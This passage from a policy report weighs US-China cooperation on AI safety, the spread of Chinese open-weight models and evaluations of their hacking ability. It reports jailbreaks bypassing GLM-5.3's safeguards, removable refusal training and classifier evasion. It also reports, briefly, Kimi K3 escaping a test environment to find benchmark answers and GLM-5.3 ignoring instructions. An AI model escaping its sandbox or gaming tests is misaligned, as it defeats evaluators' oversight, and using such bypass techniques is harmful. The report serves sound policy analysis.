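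The same split appears well beyond China. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

Even the word "safety" causes confusion. Graylin reports that Chinese regulators mostly use it to mean information security and control of politically sensitive content, and he expects proposals about runaway AI to get little support from them. He sees better prospects for joint work against criminals and terrorists who would use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. His co-contributor Paul Triolo thinks official attitudes are starting to change, and recalls a leading safety researcher joking that Xi's remarks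 on safety "could have been written by me".

### Declarations without conduct

The main objection is that Chinese companies will sign statements and then carry on as before, and the record up to 2025 supports this. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. DeepSeek signed the Chinese pledges of December 2024 but was not among the companies that renewed them the following July. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that represents China in safety discussions abroad, had no dedicated staff or budget and had taken little substantive action. A year later, Graylin found that leading Chinese laboratories still generally treated safety as regulatory compliance and gave little priority to loss of control.

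Supporters can reply that Western compliance was patchy too, and that nobody proposes to expel Western companies for it. They also point to Chinese research institutions' work since Bletchley. Triolo describes a growing network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies that can test advanced models, but he found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the most capable of them, can demand access to a company's model before release.

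Graylin concedes that Beijing gives up little with each of its offers. He asks whether an arrangement would improve on the present situation and give outsiders something new to check. A jointly recognised set of tests would do both, even if China agreed to it for tactical reasons, because other countries could compare the results.

That answers the objection well, but only if inclusion comes with conditions. A Chinese company that met the Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria would have changed its conduct before joining, whereas a summit that requires only a signature gives it no such reason to change.

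### Admitting companies and talking to governments

Much of the evidence for inclusion concerns contact between governments or scientists rather than companies. The Incidents at Sea Agreement bound two navies, WAICO's members are states, and the former officials who spoke to Chow were defending diplomacy. Washington and Beijing could continue the AI dialogue they began in September without any American company admitting a Chinese one to a safety body, and a Chinese developer could join an industry body without a treaty.

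Governments can turn an agreement into law, but they need officials who can carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if no agency can test models and set thresholds, the leaders' endorsement creates "a channel rather than a process". In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan expects each country's domestic measures to matter more than agreements between them, and expects the countries to coordinate only lightly, if at all.

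Developers know which tests they ran, what went wrong and which fixes worked, and many government agencies lack this knowledge. An industry body can share it even while diplomats argue about chips. But such a body cannot compel anyone, and even American companies find close cooperation difficult. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI came close in 2026 to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models. If those two could not settle terms, Moonshot is unlikely to get similar access soon.

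Open technical work is easier to share. People's Daily reported that the Agentic AI Foundation took on projects from both OpenAI and Alibaba in October 2026. Alibaba's project, OpenSandbox, provides isolated environments for running AI agents. American companies can inspect and use it without telling Alibaba anything about their own models.

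## The case for cooperating on some safety subjects only

Safety coordination includes both inspecting an open tool such as OpenSandbox and receiving a confidential report of an unfixed flaw, but these carry very different risks. Advocates of limited cooperation therefore want to decide subject by subject. This works only if people can tell in advance which exchanges would help a rival build stronger models or attack a system.

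### Cooperation alongside competition

The idea has supporters in China. Xiao, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

The United States and China have begun to cooperate on some safety subjects only. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for serious incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

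The United States and China kept talking in November despite new restrictions. On the 16th the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that week and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the same talks Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

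The two agreements are evidence against the suspicion that Beijing uses safety talks to win relief from chip controls, since it apparently accepted both without getting any relief. But both were also easy to accept. Neither government has said it gave up a weapon or a model, and outsiders can't easily check whether a human made a military decision.

### Why rivals cooperate and what they risk

In April 2025, 22 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, tried to work out which safety subjects rivals can share. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, begin with the reasons rivals have had for cooperating on sensitive technology:

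- No country can manage some dangers alone. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- A leading country can benefit when its rival is safer. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations.
- Rivals want to avoid misreading each other. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory.
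- Some projects cost too much for one country, such as the International Space Station.

Permissive action links are the closest parallel to AI safety. The Americans could share them because the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. A technique that stops AI systems from copying themselves might also be explainable without revealing anything sensitive, and an American developer would be safer if Chinese developers used it too.

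Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which cooperation on AI safety can do harm. It can speed up AI progress everywhere, because some safety techniques also make models more capable. An example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Cooperation can also help a rival catch up, even if both sides learn something. It can reveal secrets unrelated to AI. For example, researchers who want to estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack would do to a power grid need to know the grid's weak points. Finally, it can give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

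The usual safeguards were not designed to judge whether a particular piece of AI research is safe to share. Universities check foreign partners against sanctions lists, and American companies report some foreign investments to the government, but these checks mainly concern who the partner is.

### Which research areas are safer

Bucknall and colleagues rate four research areas against these four risks. One is verification, which means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, including safety frameworks and definitions of an AI incident. Infrastructure covers shared computers and research software, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do.

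| Research area | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

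Protocols rank as the safest subject for cooperation because they mostly record what all sides already know. They can still become political. The paper notes that World Trade Organization rules favour international standards over national ones, and that Chinese organisations have used this to make foreign companies in China follow standards those organisations had promoted. It considers such misuse the exception.

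Verification is fairly safe because the parties can decide beforehand what they will reveal. Open Skies aircraft, for example, could carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. The checking itself still carries risks. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also see how its owner protects it, and a partner who helps write the checking software could build in a way to fake compliance. Developing the software openly and paying people to find flaws in it would make such a feature harder to hide.

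Shared infrastructure is riskier because a cluster of computers bought for safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Evaluations are also risky, because testers have to get a model's best performance to find out how much harm it could do, and the techniques they use can make the model more useful. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products.

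The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements of what has leaked, and none is worse than moderate. They also obscure large differences within each area, since a test of hacking ability may reveal a lot while a test for false or biased answers reveals little. The paper does not rate the benefits of cooperation, so a low-risk subject could also be useless. It also does not advise governments against cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations.

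### Where American and Chinese concerns overlap

Talks on a subject that is safe to discuss can still achieve nothing if one side doesn't care about it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared concerns in 44 documents from 2024 or earlier, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. The researchers read the documents in their original languages, sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy they discussed, and graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

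Overlap was strong on the risks from AI systems that are unreliable or that tell users too little about how they work. Both countries also favoured using AI to improve safety and seeking advice from companies and academics. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, bias, cybersecurity, model testing, outside audits and the labelling of AI-generated content. It was weak on privacy, legal liability and limits on computing power or data.

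The two countries therefore agreed most about ordinary product safety and less about the catastrophes that make cooperation seem urgent. Even where both mentioned a danger, they could mean different things. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information on hazardous chemicals, but put this in the same category as gambling and pornography. It was checking whether a model produced forbidden content. American documents focused on how much easier it would be to build a weapon with AI than with an internet search.

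The overlap that the researchers found is partly out of date because both countries' policies have since changed. In September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published a new AI safety framework that covers nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as well as loss of control, according to Asia Society. The overlap on dangerous capabilities has therefore probably grown on the Chinese side. In the United States, President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had supplied much of the American evidence.

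Siddiqui and colleagues recommend a different setting for each group of topics. Governments would discuss tests for capabilities that threaten national security and how to keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals. Technical standards bodies would cover the reliability of commercial products and leave national security out. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that works on labelling AI-generated content, would admit Chinese companies or hold separate talks with them. Academics would discuss newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain size, in unofficial meetings.

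One of these recommendations would have governments discuss the most sensitive kind of evaluation, which seems to conflict with the risk ratings. Officials can mostly avoid this conflict by agreeing on which dangers to test for and which results are unacceptable, without exchanging the tests themselves.

### An example from biology

Suppose an American and a Chinese developer both want to know whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. They could exchange a method that states which skills to test, how to compare people who use the model with people who use only the internet, how experts should grade the results, and what score should delay a release. Or they could exchange the test questions and their models' answers.

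The method is close to a protocol, so most of it is safe to share. The exception is any instruction for getting the best performance out of a model, which the developers could leave out. Sharing the rest could also do some good, because a Chinese developer that had been testing only for forbidden content could start to measure how much real help its model gives.

The questions and answers do much worse on the same criteria:

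- A hard set of questions gives every developer a target, and shows anyone who wants the dangerous ability how close they are to it.
- Good questions reveal which steps specialists consider hardest, and a correct answer may amount to instructions.
- A company that has seen the questions can train its model to do well on exactly those, which makes later results worthless.

If companies share only the method, however, each would write its own questions, and a model might pass because the questions were easy. Bucknall and colleagues mention a possible solution, a secure computing environment that runs a test while keeping its questions private. Each side could then learn only the other's score. Early prototypes of these environments exist.

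American organisations already separate method from content in nuclear safety. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting. The agency and Anthropic together built a classifier, a program that detects dangerous requests. According to Asia Society, other developers are receiving the method through the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing even the method with a Chinese company would need more care, because knowing how a classifier works makes it easier to evade.

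### Forms of partial membership

Publication is the simplest way to share safety work. It reaches every developer, including small ones that no safety body would think of inviting. But criminals can read it too, so publication suits only information that is safe for anyone to have. The publisher also learns nothing in return.

Chinese observers could attend some meetings and comment on drafts without voting or seeing confidential reports. Western members would hear Chinese objections before settling a standard, and would reveal mainly their own plans and disagreements. American law does not necessarily prevent this. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration created exemptions that let American companies work with Chinese organisations on standards. But observers have little influence, so they may feel no more bound by the result than if they had not attended.

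Tiered membership would give Chinese companies a vote on some subjects. For example, the Frontier Model Forum could open its work on standards to any developer that met its criteria and keep reports on flaws and distillation for a smaller group. Microsoft's vulnerability-sharing programme already gives some participants more detail than others. This would bring in Chinese companies' help with standards and could give them a reason to publish safety frameworks. But information could leak from the smaller group through careless remarks or through what its members suddenly start to fix.

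A neutral third party could hold both sides' test questions, run the tests and report only the scores. That would produce comparable results, which published methods alone cannot do. It would also put both sides' secrets in one place, where a single break-in could expose them all. Finding a party that both sides trust would be hard. Asia Society describes Concordia AI as the most active link between the two safety communities, but American companies might fear that the Chinese government could demand Concordia's files. Singapore has experience testing models, but Beijing may distrust it because it signed the San Francisco Declaration.

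Direct contact between companies would be the fastest way to repair a specific flaw, because the engineers who understand it could talk to each other. It is also the hardest to supervise, and Bucknall and colleagues observe that companies and academics may know less than governments about the strategic implications of what they share. It would be safer for every developer to accept reports of flaws in its own models from anyone. A Chinese engineer could then warn an American company without learning anything confidential.

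Government channels can cover subjects on which companies can't make promises, such as military use. Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials also have fewer technical secrets to give away than developers do. But an alert about an unrepaired flaw could reach the agencies best able to exploit it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert.

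### Whether the limits would hold

Opponents can argue that selective cooperation is hard to police and tends to grow. Engineers who meet to discuss a testing method may also explain how they got their model to perform so well. Officials may put off new sanctions to protect the talks.

Past cooperation gives some support to the case for limiting cooperation to certain subjects. Bucknall and colleagues recount that American companies set up joint ventures in China to reach its market and hire its engineers, which significantly boosted the Chinese technology industry. Few people then regarded AI as a security matter, and the researchers warn that safeguards that seem sufficient before a technology is considered sensitive may not remain so.

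Supporters reply that the parties can set limits that don't depend on anyone's discretion, as the Open Skies Treaty did with its sensors. A safety body could list in writing what members may exchange, let the list expire after a year, and have someone outside the talks review it. They can also point out that keeping Chinese companies out of safety bodies does not end contact. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017.

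This reply is convincing for written standards and scheduled tests. It is weaker for regular conversations between engineers, because nobody can fix in advance what people will say. The November chip restrictions suggest that talks have not yet made Washington more lenient, but the incident channel was only two months old at the time.

### Who would do the work

Before the September agreement, Asia Society argued that an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments would hamper talks on even a well-chosen subject. It said the agencies that know how to test advanced models have little power, and the powerful agencies can't test them.

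Most of the US government's expertise in testing AI is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI let it evaluate their models, but they are not required to, and it cannot block a release. Its position is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations.

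Bessent leads the talks with China, but the Treasury has little background in AI and he has a small staff. The National Security Agency has both expertise and influence, yet an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for early talks with a rival. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, so that agencies can test its hacking abilities. But the benchmark for those tests is classified, so American officials could hardly compare it with a Chinese one.

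China divides responsibility for AI among several agencies. The Cyberspace Administration registers AI services and controls online content, the industry ministry sets technical standards, and the security ministries handle cybercrime and intelligence. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but cannot direct the others. No agency has both the skill to evaluate advanced models and authority across all these fields. Several member institutions of the China AI Safety and Development Association test models, though the association itself does not. One of these institutions, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List.

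Asia Society blames the failure of the talks that began in Geneva in May 2024 on a lack of supporting institutions with technical skill and authority over advanced models. Diplomats and White House staff ran the talks, which did not survive the change of American president. New leaders often drop their predecessors' projects, so the talks might have ended even with such institutions behind them.

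Unlike the earlier dialogue, the new one first met within the regular US-China trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That gives it senior officials and a reason to keep meeting. But trade negotiators don't specialize in testing models, and the arrangement puts AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs. Advocates of limited cooperation want to keep safety and trade separate, but under this arrangement either side could hold up safety work to gain something on trade.

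The two sides can also misread each other's motives. Chinese researchers say they need access to a model to assess its safety properly, but Washington can easily take this as an attempt to obtain American technology. Close ties between American developers and their government strengthen Beijing's belief that those companies serve the national-security state.

Asia Society suggests starting with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, since neither government wants the knowledge to reach anyone else. It considers cyberattacks much harder to discuss because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. The National Nuclear Security Administration could contribute two years of experience testing models under secrecy. Chinese testing institutes do not appear to have similar working relationships with their country's biosecurity experts or security agencies, so Beijing may have to build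 them before its officials can compare results.

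## How far a Western coalition can reach Chinese open-weight models

Excluding Chinese developers from safety bodies does little harm if few people use their models, or if membership would not have changed how the developers release them. Several organisations have measured how widely people use these models and how dangerous they are. The evidence on whether membership would change releases is indirect, and comes mostly from what Chinese companies have done as outsiders.

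### How widely people use Chinese models

The most cited figures come from Hugging Face, which in August 2026 counted more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models over six months, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*). Its spring report found that Chinese models made up 41% of all downloads on the platform, more than American ones (龙, *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*).

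A download is a request for a model's files. Three billion downloads in six months is more than 16 million a day, so automated systems probably make most of the requests, for instance by fetching the files again whenever a company starts a new server. But a company that downloads a model once can use it to serve millions of customers. The count also excludes downloads from other sites and everyone who uses a model through an app or a paid service.

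Some Chinese models attract few downloads. A month after its release, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Another measure is the number of derivatives, which are models that people have made by retraining, compressing or otherwise altering an existing one. In its fall report, published on 30 November, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen team had claimed more than 300,000 in August, when Hugging Face's figure was about half that. The team may be counting models on other sites too. Derivatives matter for safety because they inherit much of what the original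 learned. But many are compressed copies that hardly anyone uses, and the count leaves out versions that companies keep private.

Claims that Chinese models receive far more calls each week than foreign ones usually rely on data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account and ranks them by how many tokens, or fragments of text, they process. In mid-2026 its six most popular models all came from Chinese organisations, as 龙 reported, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. The rankings exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, people who use ChatGPT, and anyone who runs a model privately. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch models to save money, which favours cheap ones. Vercel, a platform for building websites and apps, reported that open models handled nearly a third of its AI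 requests in June, but that figure includes models from every country.

Price explains much of the demand. In September, DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for its V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to People's Daily.

Some well-known American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen, and the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Kimi, as Maxwell wrote, citing Reuters. People's Daily cites a December 2025 Bloomberg report that Meta used Qwen and other models to help train one of its own systems. Download counts capture little of this use. Companies don't have to disclose it, so nobody knows how typical these three are.

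### What safety tests have found

Western testers can examine an open-weight model without its developer's help. CAISI (now abbreviated CAISSI), a centre run by the standards agency NIST, has tested a series of Chinese models this way. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre downloaded Zhipu's June model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers.

One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version and the patch that repairs it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. The last three ran with their outer safeguards switched off so that CAISI could measure their full ability.

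CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help an attacker. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safeguards). But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an attack without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI ran these tests with the model's refusal training intact, and noted that anyone with the weights can remove it, so a determined attacker would get more help than these results suggest.

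Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, was stronger. It scored 32% on ExploitBench in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. It never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack, whereas the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this shows that the model can break into small, weakly protected systems. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

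Zhipu's GLM-5.3 followed in August. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking, as Anthropic's researchers noted in their study. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has campaigned for tighter controls on Chinese laboratories, so other testers' results are useful here. Irregular, an AI security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Progress has been quick. At the end of 2025,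 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test that Irregular discusses in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on the test. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3. Hugging Face's fall report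 estimates a gap of two to five months in general ability. CAISI's overall measure placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Most of these tests are about hacking, and there is much less public evidence on biological weapons.

There is little evidence yet that GLM-5.3 has caused serious harm. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, although its weights had been public for more than a month. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports this as an argument against banning open models. Lambert's observation is a fair point against the more alarming predictions, but an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with Zhipu, and investigators can't always tell which model helped write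 an attack.

### Why influence has to come before release

A developer cannot monitor or block people who run their own copies of its model. Copies of the weights keep the model's training to refuse certain requests, but UK AISI explains that users can often undo this training easily. British testers had little need to do so with DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it refused tasks only occasionally and they could get past a refusal by asking again.

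A safety body could change only what a developer does before publishing the weights. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test the model, delay the release or withhold the weights.

Kimi K3 shows how little testing achieves without a prior agreement with the developer. The British and American institutes published their first results on 23 July. By then, Moonshot was already offering the model on its own service and had promised to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. If Moonshot had belonged to the coalition, they could have had earlier and fuller access. Membership could also have committed Moonshot in advance to stopping the release if the tests gave a certain result. This matters more than access, because four days is very little time to negotiate such a commitment.

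Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay. Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Of these protections, only the training to reject malicious tasks is part of the weights.

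Zhipu worked with vetted security partners during a two-week delay, then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A month later, Anthropic's researchers could still get past the safeguards. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a two-week delay gives defenders about 7% to 12% more time to prepare. That is useful, but a coordinating body would have to ask for delays of months to make a substantial difference.

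Withholding the weights would be the most effective measure and the hardest to obtain. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. Chinese companies, however, win foreign users by offering models they can download and modify, which particularly appeals to developing countries that want to run AI on their own terms. The Chinese government has also committed itself to open-source AI as an "international public good" (Lim and Wen, 2026, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*). A safety body would have to persuade a company to give up its main advantage abroad and go against a policy that Xi has personally promoted, and there is no evidence that membership would be enough to do so.

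A new member's earlier models would remain in circulation whatever it agreed to. Even a very strict safety framework at Alibaba, for example, would not change the Qwen copies that people have already downloaded.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data should protect against misuse for longer than teaching the model to refuse, because users can't bring out a skill the model never learned. Someone could still retrain the model on the missing material, but that takes data, money and expertise.

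Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. It announced the model on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that, on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

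The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them, the score would have risen by 57 points from Kimi K3 to the new model, and the cuts reduced that gain by less than ten points. The new model was still a far better hacking tool than Kimi K3. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rise, and a developer can't remove that skill without ruining the product.

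Moonshot kept most of that programming skill. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, which is within a point of Claude Opus 5.5's score. Other Chinese developers therefore have less reason to fear that similar cuts would drive away customers.

Opponents of admitting Chinese developers can point out that Moonshot curbed the hacking ability of its new Kimi model without belonging to any Western safety body. It had other reasons to act. Kimi K3 had drawn criticism in August for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and the White House had accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that the announcement also came as fears of AI-assisted hacking were growing. Public tests and political pressure may produce some restraint on their own.

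One company's restraint achieves little if its competitors do nothing similar. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so an attacker deterred by the cuts could download that instead and do slightly better. A body that both companies belonged to could set a limit for both. The Frontier Model Forum can't do this while neither is a member, but a Chinese industry association could if it had the authority to enforce the limit.

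### When misusers switch models

Displacement, the move from models with a safeguard to models without it, also reduces how much misuse Western safeguards prevent. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 attempts to misuse AI use models from members of a Western-only coalition, and the members' safeguards stop 80% of those 60, or 48. In half of those 48 cases, the person gives up. In the other 24, the person switches to a model outside the coalition, where 70% of attempts succeed, or 16.8 on average. The safeguards have then prevented 31.2 successful attempts rather than 48, assuming that all 48 would have succeeded without them.

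The result depends heavily on how many people switch and how well the other models serve them:

| Blocked users who switch | Success rate after switching | Successes after switching | Net attempts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 12 | 36 |
| Half | 70% | 16.8 | 31.2 |
| All | 70% | 33.6 | 14.4 |
| All | 90% | 43.2 | 4.8 |

Western safeguards help in every row, so displacement is no reason to abandon them. But their benefit shrinks as switching becomes easier and as models outside the coalition become more capable, a trend recorded in the 2026 tests. Cost is unlikely to stop many people from switching. UK AISI calculated that a long attack on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

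The example leaves out the other 40 attempts, which used models from outside the coalition from the start. At the same 70% success rate, 28 of them succeed. Suppose Chinese developers joined and filtered their training data well enough to cut the success rate to 50%. Eight fewer of these attempts would succeed, along with 4.8 fewer of those that had switched. Most of the gain from including Chinese developers would therefore come from attempts that Western safeguards never affected.

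All of these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic know how many accounts they close for misuse, but not where those users go next.

### Reaching the models without the developers

The United States could also combine testing, standards and restrictions for Chinese models, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has dismissed the security concerns, saying that excellent open-source models "should be used".

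The US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and services from their systems and stop buying them, according to a 27 October Energy Department notice cited by People's Daily. The stated reasons included supply-chain and data-security risks. The ban may protect government data, but it applies to only one developer and does not limit what criminals can download.

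The Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed making American companies disclose publicly when they use Chinese models, perhaps on their websites. Maxwell reported in November that they favour this over outright restrictions, which could anger industry and Beijing. Two Republican members of Congress, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, have opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models.

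Disclosure would fill the largest gap in the adoption figures by showing how many companies use Chinese models as Airbnb does. It might also drive away customers who distrust Chinese technology. Its effect on safety would be weaker, because a company can disclose that it uses Qwen without testing the model. Some companies that buy software built on a derivative of a Chinese model would not know what to disclose.

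American open-weight models could win over some of these users, though their smaller size has been one weakness. In most months of 2026 up to August, the largest new American model had fewer than 130 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), while the largest Chinese one had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026). The success of gpt-oss suggests that developers will choose an American open model if it is good enough.

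A popular American alternative to Chinese open-weight models would put more of the world's AI products under safety practices that Western bodies can influence, and would reduce China's market share. It would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because attackers could still choose Chinese models such as Kimi or GLM.

Rules for hosts, the companies that run models for customers, would reach more of the dangerous uses. People's Daily reported that Amazon Web Services began offering GLM-5.3 in October through Bedrock, its service for renting models, and that Microsoft has offered DeepSeek's R1. The US government could require hosts to verify their customers, screen for attacks and close the accounts of people who misuse the models. For hosted copies, this would restore the safeguards that are lost when a developer publishes the weights.

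Many people who wanted to misuse the largest models would struggle to run them without a hosting company. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so even a heavily compressed copy needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times what an ordinary laptop has. Smaller models are harder to control. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which gained likes on Hugging Face faster than any earlier model, has 27 billion parameters, and a compressed copy fits on a good home computer. Well-funded attackers could also rent machines and install a large model themselves, or use a host in a country without rules on hosting these models.

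Large hosts also have some influence before release. Amazon could refuse to offer Zhipu's next model unless outside testers had examined it before Zhipu published the weights. Amazon's Bedrock service offers a Zhipu model even though Zhipu is on the US Entity List, and Zhipu presumably wants to keep those customers. Amazon could make this demand without admitting Zhipu to any safety body or telling it anything confidential. But Zhipu could still publish the weights and do without Amazon, and a host that earns money from a popular model has little reason to refuse it unless competing hosts must do the same.

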